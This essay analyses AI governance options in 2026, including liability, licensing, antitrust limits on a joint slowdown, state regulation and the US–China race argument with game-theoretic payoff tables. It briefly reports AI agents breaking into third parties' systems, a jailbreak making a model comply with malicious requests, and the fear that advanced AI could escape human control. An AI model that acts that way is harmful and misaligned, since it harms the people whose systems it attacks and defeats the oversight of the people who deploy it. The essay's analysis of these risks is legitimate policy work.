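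The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and when suing after rare accidents costs less than checking everyone beforehand. He argued that regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims might never manage to sue. Sacks can fairly claim that AI meets Shavell's first condition for liability, since developers understand their models better than any agency does. Amodei himself concedes that regulators often lack the information to make the right decisions. *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, adds that existing liability law is flexible and that audits and assessments take time and money startups cannot spare.

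The argument fails for the largest risks because bankruptcy limits a company's loss to what it is worth, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harm greater than that. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If we round that to $1 trillion, a precaution that cuts the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $20 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company. A company that cared only about liability would not spend $5 billion on it.

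For smaller harms, the law has gaps. Sinha points out that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in attacked third parties, so customers would not have punished OpenAI for it by buying elsewhere. Hugging Face could sue, but product-liability law mainly covers goods already on the market, and these models were still being tested. A negligence claim would fit better. Companies in some trades, such as blasting, must pay for the damage they cause to others even if they were careful, and a court or legislature could extend that rule to training frontier models.

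The law on design defects is also hard to apply to AI. Since an influential 1998 restatement of American law, courts have tended to decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes as closer to negligence than to strict liability. The injured person usually has to show that a reasonable safer design existed. If researchers do not know how to build a reliably aligned model, the victim may have no safer design to point to.

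Legislators have closed some gaps. In California, a defendant can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (The National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) compares Sacks's position with the EU's revised liability directive, but the EU adopted that directive alongside the AI Act, not in place of it. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

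Insurance could strengthen liability. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the operators must also hold a licence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that holding companies liable is reasonable but is not an argument against regulation, because a government can have both. Liability would still be useful under an approval system, because a certificate cannot cover every way a model might injure someone.

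### Code and research may be protected speech

American courts treat some software as speech, and the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him it was a munition and he would need an export licence. He sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because the system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no meaningful review by a court.

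The ruling is narrower than people often suppose. The majority did not decide whether the machine-readable form of a program is speech, and said it was not treating all software as expressive. A few months later the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. Later decisions gave software weaker protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on a DVD-copying program, because the ban targeted what the program did and not what it expressed.

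Model weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program, because a training process produces them and nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an author's ideas. A developer could reply that publishing weights shares research, and that a model's answers are speech which readers have a right to receive. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Researchers who publish papers on training methods have a stronger constitutional claim than developers who publish weights.

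A limit on compute would probably survive a free-speech challenge because it regulates conduct, as a limit on a factory's emissions does. Disclosure laws are milder but more open to challenge, because they compel companies to speak. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. A requirement to publish safety reports is easier to defend where the reports state facts about a company's own product.

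### Regulation may serve the companies it governs

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A small group of companies gains a great deal from a favourable rule, while each consumer loses too little to fight it. Stigler wrote that industries want the state to give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, control substitutes and help fix prices. As evidence, he showed that American states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways had more to lose to trucking.

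AI rules could do several of these things. A licence requirement could keep out new companies, a ban on open weights could remove a substitute, and an agreed pace could protect the leaders from being overtaken. Sacks is among those who accuse Amodei of regulatory capture. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the call for coordination as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

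Anthropic answers that its proposals burden the largest companies most. It said in late 2025 that it had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. Kahn reports that Amodei also favours rules that would leave room for open-weight models. Sinha adds that companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them, and that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026.

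An exemption for small companies would no longer protect a startup that wanted to train a frontier model. It would have to meet the full requirements just as it began to compete with the leading companies. If a training run costs several billion dollars, a $20 million audit adds less than 1%, but a two-year wait for a licence could put the startup out of business.

Capture also varies with what the regulator controls. Until 1978 one American agency set airline fares and routes, and it admitted no new major airline in four decades. The FAA separately checked whether aircraft were safe. Congress abolished most of the fare and route controls and kept the safety rules. Stigler's theory is a stronger objection to rules that limit how many companies may build AI, or how fast they may all develop it, than to tests that any competent company could pass.

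### Why antitrust law hinders a joint slowdown

Amodei's second step, coordination among companies, could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or cutting output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by whether they harm competition more than they help it. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a cut in output, in which case a safety justification would probably not make it legal.

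Even when a court weighs the benefits of an agreement between competitors, it does not easily count safety as one. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are left to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

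On 18 September 2026, subscribers filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed it, and that this makes their subscriptions worth less, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs acknowledge possible safety risks. They will have to prove an actual agreement, and several executives praising one essay may not amount to that. A company that loses such a case pays three times the damages.

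Officials distinguish sharing safety information from agreeing on the pace of development. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the same reasoning would cover model weaknesses and incident reports, but not necessarily release dates or the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company need not wait for an exemption before starting safety work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, described combining regulation with an exemption as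 "moat-digging".

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted official guidance instead. The Justice Department resumed giving advance opinions on planned conduct in July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew one it had issued in 1987, according to Lent and Schwartz's *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (2026). These opinions also do not stop customers or state officials from suing.

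Cooperation on safety can also hold back improvements. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a common safety standard might likewise stop trying to exceed it.

Antitrust law does not prevent one company from slowing down alone, as Sacks says, or Congress from setting a limit for everyone. Companies may lobby together for a statute, and obeying it is not a conspiracy. Companies that want a joint slowdown therefore have a reason to seek legislation.

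### How far states may regulate AI sold nationwide

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Courts can also strike down a state law that treats all businesses alike if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Developers argue that one strict state could set the rules for the whole country, because a company will not train a separate model for each state.

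The Supreme Court heard much the same argument about pork. California, which gets nearly all its pork from other states, banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Producers said this forced California's rules on farmers elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the court upheld the dismissal of their case and refused to strike down a law merely because it had effects outside the state. The justices disagreed on how to weigh burdens against benefits, so an AI developer with better evidence of a law's burden could still win. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are easier to defend than the pork rule, since a company can publish a report in California without changing its model.

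Congress can settle the matter by overriding state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

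A federal suit against a state may fail before a judge decides the main question. The Justice Department sued Michigan over a law requiring cage-free eggs, claiming that a federal egg law overrode it. The judge dismissed the case because the government had not shown that the state law harmed it, according to CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production*. Suits by the AI task force could fail for the same reason.

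The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with a sponsor from each party, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, now wants a federal minimum that states could exceed. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress in September not to override state AI laws at all. A federal minimum would preserve the states' role but leave developers with several sets of rules.

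### Delay costs lives and wealth

A rule that holds back a useful product harms the people who would have used it. Sacks says an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Amodei, who wants such a regulator, has a similar worry about medicine. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates and fears that they will jam the current approval system.

Drug regulators can cause harm by approving drugs too quickly or too slowly. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, which spared many families. But American patients waited years longer than Europeans for other drugs. Officials get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, so a cautious regulator tends to wait too long.

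The harm from delaying AI depends on how long the delay lasts, and it can be weighed against the risk. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year, so that a three-month delay would mean about 250,000 more deaths. If that delay cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth by one in 10,000, it would save about 800,000 lives on average, but only about 80,000 if it cut the chance by one in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the reduction in risk well enough to choose between the last two cases. Testing that takes weeks is therefore much easier to justify than testing that takes years, and a wait during which nobody does safety research is hard to justify at all.

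### Three hard cases

Encryption software shows how controls on copyable goods can fail. In the 1990s the United States allowed companies to export only weakened versions freely. Phil Zimmermann wrote a strong encryption program called PGP, which spread abroad over the internet in 1991. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use the weakened versions. Published model weights spread as easily as encryption software. However, Zimmermann could write his program alone on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips. A regulator can therefore act before a model is trained or published, which was not possible with encryption software.

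Synthetic DNA resembles a general-purpose AI model more closely. Laboratories order it by post for vaccines, research and many other purposes, and the seller cannot be sure what a customer will do with it. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order fragments for about $100,000. Many suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous organisms and check the customer, and the United States has long relied mainly on guidance to encourage this. Comparing orders with lists works without knowing the intended use, but it catches only listed hazards. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft showed that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Tests for listed dangers in AI models likewise miss dangers that are not on the list.

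A model that a company keeps for itself is like a drug that never leaves the laboratory. Such a drug needs no FDA permission, though rules on worker safety, waste and narcotics still apply. The comparison works while the model has no network connection and does no important work. But a connected model can reach other people's computers or help design its successor, which makes a live virus a better comparison. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a laboratory in her building. Internal rules for AI could become stricter as a company gives a model more access.

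### Which methods survive

Each of the six methods copes with some of the differences and not with others.

| Method | Differences it copes with | Differences that weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | General use, capture and delay, because no official has to approve anything | Harm beyond what a company can pay, and open models with no obvious defendant |
| Disclosure | The missing test and harm before sale, if it covers internal use | Open weights, since a report does not stop a release, and claims of compelled speech |
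| Self-certification with recalls | General use, and delay, if officials can write standards for listed harms | The missing test, harm before sale and open weights |
| Pre-market approval | Open weights, if publication needs its own approval, and harm beyond what a company can pay | The missing test, harm before sale, capture, delay and perhaps speech |
| Licence for the activity | General use, harm before sale and harm beyond what a company can pay | Capture and delay, and speech if it covers publishing research |
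| Prohibition | Harm before sale, open weights and harm beyond what a company can pay | The missing test, because officials must recognise what is forbidden, and the loss of benefits |

Sacks's preferred method works best for frequent, moderate harms with a victim who can sue. Rare disasters call for a licence to train the most capable models and use them internally, with separate approval before anyone publishes a model's weights. Licensing and prior approval are also the methods most open to regulatory capture, delay and legal challenge. Congress could reduce all three problems by requiring narrow criteria, a fixed deadline for each decision and judicial review of refusals, the safeguards that the *Bernstein* majority found missing.

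## The race argument, premise by premise

Even a well-designed American AI licence would not bind a developer in Beijing. The race argument starts from that fact. Politicians usually make it in a sentence, but it rests on four premises:

- P1: The rival will not stop if we stop.
- P2: The rival will overtake us during our halt.
- P3: A rival's lead would be worse than the risk that our halt removes.
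- P4: Nothing cheaper than staying ahead would protect us from the rival.

The conclusion is that we should not halt.

If China would stop too, the argument gives no reason against a halt, and the remaining question is how each country could verify that the other had stopped. If China would continue but could not catch up in time, the argument limits how long a halt can last but does not rule one out. If a Chinese lead would do less harm than continued development, the United States should halt even though it expects to fall behind. If a measure with fewer drawbacks, such as keeping advanced chips out of China, would protect the United States, it could halt and rely on that instead.

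Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true. A government may still reasonably act on a 41% chance of a very bad outcome, but it has to weigh that chance against the danger of continuing AI development.

### Three versions and who holds them

The broadest version of the race argument opposes any binding rule that might slow developers. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, comes closest to it. On 13 September 2026 he told CNN that China would "overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the country its edge (Reuters 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). President Trump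 said that month that failing to win AI would put the country "in a very bad position" (Phillips 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*). But he also allowed that some guardrails were possible, and his administration had used export controls to hold back American models that summer, so he does not apply this version consistently.

A narrower version of the race argument opposes only a unilateral pause. David Sacks told CBS News on 14 September, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He also opposes new regulation, but mainly because he thinks liability is enough. Amodei restated his own rejection of a pause on 30 November, basing it on AI's benefits and his estimate of the risk as well as on China. He wrote that he believes developers can build AI safely, but that "if we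 ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The third version of the argument sets a limit on slowing. In his September essay, Amodei accepted slowing AI development within democracies, but only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If democracies slowed further, he wrote, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said by 16 September that AI companies should be accountable for what they create and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. That position is compatible with binding rules as long as they do not erase the US lead.

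Johnson also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should", and Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and pace themselves, according to ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Yet a voluntary three-month slowdown by the leading companies would shrink the country's lead as much as a compulsory one. The main difference is that a law would also stop the other American developers from carrying on. If Johnson and Sacks accept a voluntary slowdown, they must object to a compulsory one for some reason other than China. Phillips reports one such reason, Johnson's view that legislatures tend to cover things with "red tape and hyper-regulation".

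Chinese commentators see less difference between the American camps. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes several experts who say that both camps want to contain China. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecom industry, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Amodei's essay gives the charge some support, because it combines pacing with tighter controls on chip exports. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, but Anthropic later postponed its next pretraining run. These views matter for P1 because Chinese leaders who see an American slowdown as a form of pressure have less reason to match it.

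### What "winning" would consist of

Trump says that whoever wins with AI wins, but he has not explained what the winner would have. In its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Anthropic says the word "race" can give the "false impression that there is a finish line". It describes an ongoing contest on four fronts: building the most capable models, adopting AI at home, supplying it to the rest of the world, and keeping society stable while the economy changes. Anthropic considers the first most important but accepts that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster and sold them more cheaply.

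Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, names two ways to win the AI race. One is to publish the open-weight model that everybody else builds on, where he thinks China already leads. The other is to reach superintelligence first. He argues that Amodei's plan threatens America's chances of both, because inspectors and release tests would discourage American open-weight models.

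P3 depends heavily on the choice of definition. If the first country to reach superintelligence would keep a permanent advantage, being a few weeks late could be as bad as being years late. If the contest has no finish line, a country that falls behind in 2028 may recover in 2029, and a short halt would do much less harm. Anthropic takes a position between these. It denies that there is a finish line, but it expects AI to speed up AI research, so that an advantage in compute grows into a lasting lead. It also urges the United States to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. If leads compound in that way, the effect could be close to that of a finish line.

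### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk

P3 compares two harms, and a small calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Count a disaster caused by AI as 100 units of harm, and a world that China leads without a disaster as D units. Let r be the chance of a disaster, from any country's AI, if the United States continues. Let s be the chance if it halts and China takes the lead. Halting is then better when

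100r > 100s + (1 − s)D.

Suppose r is 20% and s is 10%. Halting is then better only if D is below about 11, meaning that Chinese leadership would be less than about a ninth as bad as a disaster. If s is also 20%, halting is never better, however mild Chinese leadership would be. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two disputes that people often confuse. One is about how careful Chinese developers would be, which affects s. The other is about what the Chinese government would do with a lead, which affects D.

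Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects would run risks "that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even without an accident China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. An American government testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights.

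These findings mainly concern misuse and provide much less evidence about loss of control. The best-documented cases of models breaking into real systems in 2026 involved American models. Chinese companies may have had similar incidents and not reported them, or their models may have been too weak to cause any. Either way, the record does not justify confidence that American companies are preventing the risks that Chinese companies would run.

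Anthropic argues that China could use a lead in AI for repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish other people, it says, and powerful AI could remove that limit. It cites Xinjiang, where security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities, and adds that China exports such tools to other autocrats. The abuse is real, but the Chinese government built that system with AI far weaker than today's best models. It did not need a lead over the United States to do so, so an American lead would not by itself prevent more such abuse.

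In the military part of its argument, Anthropic says that a government could put a new ability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating a swarm of drones, into use within weeks. Its main example is its own Mythos Preview model, which the makers of the Firefox browser used to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. Had a Chinese company built such a model first, China's hackers could have found flaws like these before anyone repaired them. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its product as powerful, but it at least identifies a specific ability, a victim and a period of months in which being first would matter.

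Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, asks for that kind of detail and finds little of it in Amodei's essay. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead on test scores, cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics, manufacturing or adoption, and different countries may lead on each. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other and the other side cannot counter it.

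Bauschard's objection works best against the claim about drones. Fielding drones takes minerals, factories, trained crews and transport, and a better model does little to provide them. China already makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and it would keep that advantage whether or not American companies paused. Amodei answers, in an interview (Schneider, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*), that future AI would resemble a new country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner, who could speed up science, the economy and military planning at the same time. If that happens, factories may matter less. But such systems do not exist yet, and the military case for P3 is much stronger for them than for today's models.

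Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that advanced AI might escape human control, yet when he discusses China he assumes that the same AI would obey the Chinese government. If a Chinese system escaped control, China would gain nothing, and Americans would face the danger their halt was meant to avoid. People who fear extinction therefore have more to gain from an agreement that binds both countries than from a halt that China ignores.

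Trying to stay far ahead could itself provoke a conflict. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another. This risk counts more against Anthropic's goal of a 12- to 24-month lead than against a narrow lead. It also means that D alone is not enough for the comparison in P3, because the calculation above leaves out the risk of war from continuing to race.

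The cyber case is the best-supported part of P3. But in Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese hackers do great damage even though Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, about where the company says they are today. The harm in that scenario comes from China having very capable AI at all, and an American lead of a few months does not prevent it. This makes it hard to defend the premise that no measure with fewer downsides would protect the country.

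### Cheaper protection than staying ahead

Anthropic proposes several such protections in the same paper. It wants the government to stop the smuggling of advanced chips, close the gap that lets Chinese companies rent them in foreign data centres, and act against distillation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's similar answer to the worry about China, which is that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may already be able to steal model weights from American companies, and he wants Congress to make them fix this before they train more powerful models. If a company with poor security races ahead, China could steal the model it builds.

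Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, looked for measures that would be worth taking even if the risks turn out to be small and that would not put cautious countries at a disadvantage. Their list includes technology for checking compliance with future agreements and better defences against disruptions caused by AI. They remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks.

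None of these measures would protect the country completely. Some chips get past chip controls, and the controls may encourage China to build its own supply. Defences take time to install, and a defender without the best model may not know which flaws to repair. P4 is false as an absolute claim, because these measures provide some protection. They would not make a halt of several years safe if China continued, but would mainly make a short halt or a moderate slowdown less dangerous.

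### Would the argument also forbid aviation safety rules?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would justify something that nearly everyone rejects. To test the race argument, put airliners in place of AI. After the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, Airbus kept building aircraft. It delivered 863 that year, while Boeing delivered 380. Boeing is also a large defence contractor, so the country had some strategic interest in its health. The rival did not stop and it pulled ahead, yet hardly anyone thinks the FAA should have let the aircraft keep flying. (Regulators elsewhere grounded it too, so Boeing would have lost many of those sales in any case.)

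The argument fails for airliners because P3 is false for them. A third crash would have been much worse than losing sales to Airbus. Without P3, as in the slogan "whoever wins with AI wins", the argument would count against almost any safety rule in an industry with foreign competitors. Including P3 avoids this objection, but supporters then have to show why falling behind in AI is worse than falling behind in airliners.

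The usual reply is that AI is a strategic good, which affects a country's power as well as its income. Amodei wrote in June that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence", citing Mythos Preview as evidence. Losing a military advantage can expose a country to coercion, a different kind of harm from the years of lost income that losing a market can cost a company. This is a good reason to treat a long unilateral halt in AI differently from the grounding of one aircraft.

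The race argument is a weaker case against safety rules than against a halt, because governments impose safety rules on strategic goods too. After the American nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy created a strict certification programme for the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface. It did this during the arms race with the Soviet Union. The programme served a military purpose, since a submarine lost in an accident cannot fight. An AI agent that attacks targets nobody chose is also less useful in war.

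Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, made this argument in November 2025, when the main proposals concerned disclosure and testing. The argument does not apply to a pause, or to the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed a year later.

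### Which measures each version rules out

| Measure | "No binding rules" | "No unilateral pause" | "No slowing beyond the lead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Rules it out if compulsory | Allows it | Allows it |
| Audit | Rules it out if compulsory | Allows it | Allows it, unless training has to wait a long time for the results |
| Release delay | Rules it out if compulsory | Allows it | Allows it in most cases, since development continues |
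| Pacing | Rules it out if compulsory | Allows it | Allows it up to the size of the lead |
| Pause or halt | Rules it out if compulsory | Rules it out | Rules it out if it lasts longer than the lead |
| Permanent ban | Rules it out | Rules it out | Rules it out |

The entries assume China does not take the same step. Johnson rejects a transnational regulator, but even he expects Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another" on AI.

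Delaying model releases may shrink the American lead less than it seems, because Chinese developers learn from American models after release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that holding models back would probably preserve the real gap, while limits on compute would narrow it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States can pace AI development, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

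The size of a country's lead limits how long it can slow down without falling behind. If American developers work at 75% of their normal speed and China's speed does not change, they lose three months of their lead every year. A six-month lead would then allow two years at that speed, or a complete stop of six months. Because the Sanders-Casar pause is open-ended, nobody could tell in advance whether it would outlast the lead.

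Supporters of such a budget may never agree to use it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that no one had a clear answer. Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" to make room for pacing. Unless someone names a number, "no slowing beyond the lead" can become "no slowing yet" every time the question comes up, and in practice it would rule out as much as the broadest version does.

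### What Americans tell pollsters

Wiblin says that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. The figures match a survey of 3,128 adults that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security, between 25 April and 5 May 2025. When Gallup asked which the government should put first, 80% chose maintaining rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

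The result is strong evidence that few Americans want to drop all rules to speed up AI development. It is weaker evidence about a halt, because respondents were not told how much slower development would be. The question also combined AI safety with data security, which people may support for other reasons, and did not mention China.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. About 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only about 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible. People in the 64% may have imagined a rule that every country follows. Wiblin also cites a poll, which he does not name, in which 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Respondents could give either answer to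 that question without agreeing to give anything up.

Most respondents in each of these surveys could still accept the race argument against a unilateral pause. To find out, a pollster would have to ask whether people would support slowing American development even if China did not slow down, and state how long the delay would last.

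## The race as a game between two states

Each government in an AI race decides partly by guessing what the other will do, though politicians who use the race argument usually treat China's behaviour as fixed. Game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent decisions, can show when a self-interested state should continue AI development and when it should stop.

A strategy is dominant if it gives a player the best result whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND devised the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). The police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other,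 whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

People who claim that no country can halt while its rivals proceed usually assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by continuing whatever the other does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, counts 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and never rank two outcomes equally. Four of these games are enough to show how much the race argument depends on which game the United States and China are playing.

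### A worked example

Suppose each country either pauses or continues, and that the results, if no catastrophe happens, are as follows.

| | China pauses | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 50 each | US −20, China 100 |
| **US continues** | US 100, China −20 | 40 each on average |

The 40 is an average because each country has an even chance of winning the race (100) or losing it (−20). A catastrophe costs both countries 400 points, including one that has paused. It happens with probability p1 if one country continues and p2 if both do. If both pause, there is no catastrophe. The expected results are then:

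- Continuing while the other country pauses: 100(1 − p1) − 400p1 = 100 − 500p1
- Pausing while the other country continues: −20(1 − p1) − 400p1 = −20 − 380p1
- Both continuing: 40(1 − p2) − 400p2 = 40 − 440p2

Four pairs of probabilities produce four different games.

| p1 and p2 | Both pause | Continue alone | Pause alone | Both continue | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 50 | 75 | −39 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
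| 15% and 20% | 50 | 25 | −77 | −48 | Stag hunt |
| 5% and 25% | 50 | 75 | −39 | −70 | Chicken |
| 15% and 30% | 50 | 25 | −77 | −92 | Pausing is always better |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by continuing, whether its rival pauses (75 against 50) or continues (−4 against −39). Both therefore continue and get −4, although both would have got 50 by pausing. An agreement to pause would fail unless a country that broke it expected to lose more than the 25 points it gained.

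The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. In this game each country does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both continue. Each country prefers that both pause, but will pause only if it is confident enough that the other will too. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 50q − 77(1 − q) and continuing is worth 25q − 48(1 − q). Pausing is better when q is above about 54%.

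In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and the worst result comes when neither does. A country that is sure its rival will continue should pause, because pausing yields −39 and continuing yields −70, but it should continue if it is sure its rival will pause. Each government therefore gains by convincing the other that it will never stop, so a vow to race may be a bluff.

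With the fourth pair of probabilities, pausing is dominant. A country would pause even if it knew that its rival would take the lead.

In all four games, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −20, so the games differ only in their estimates of risk. If the United States is certain that China will continue, it should continue too in the first two games and pause in the last two. Someone can therefore accept that China will not stop and still reject the race argument.

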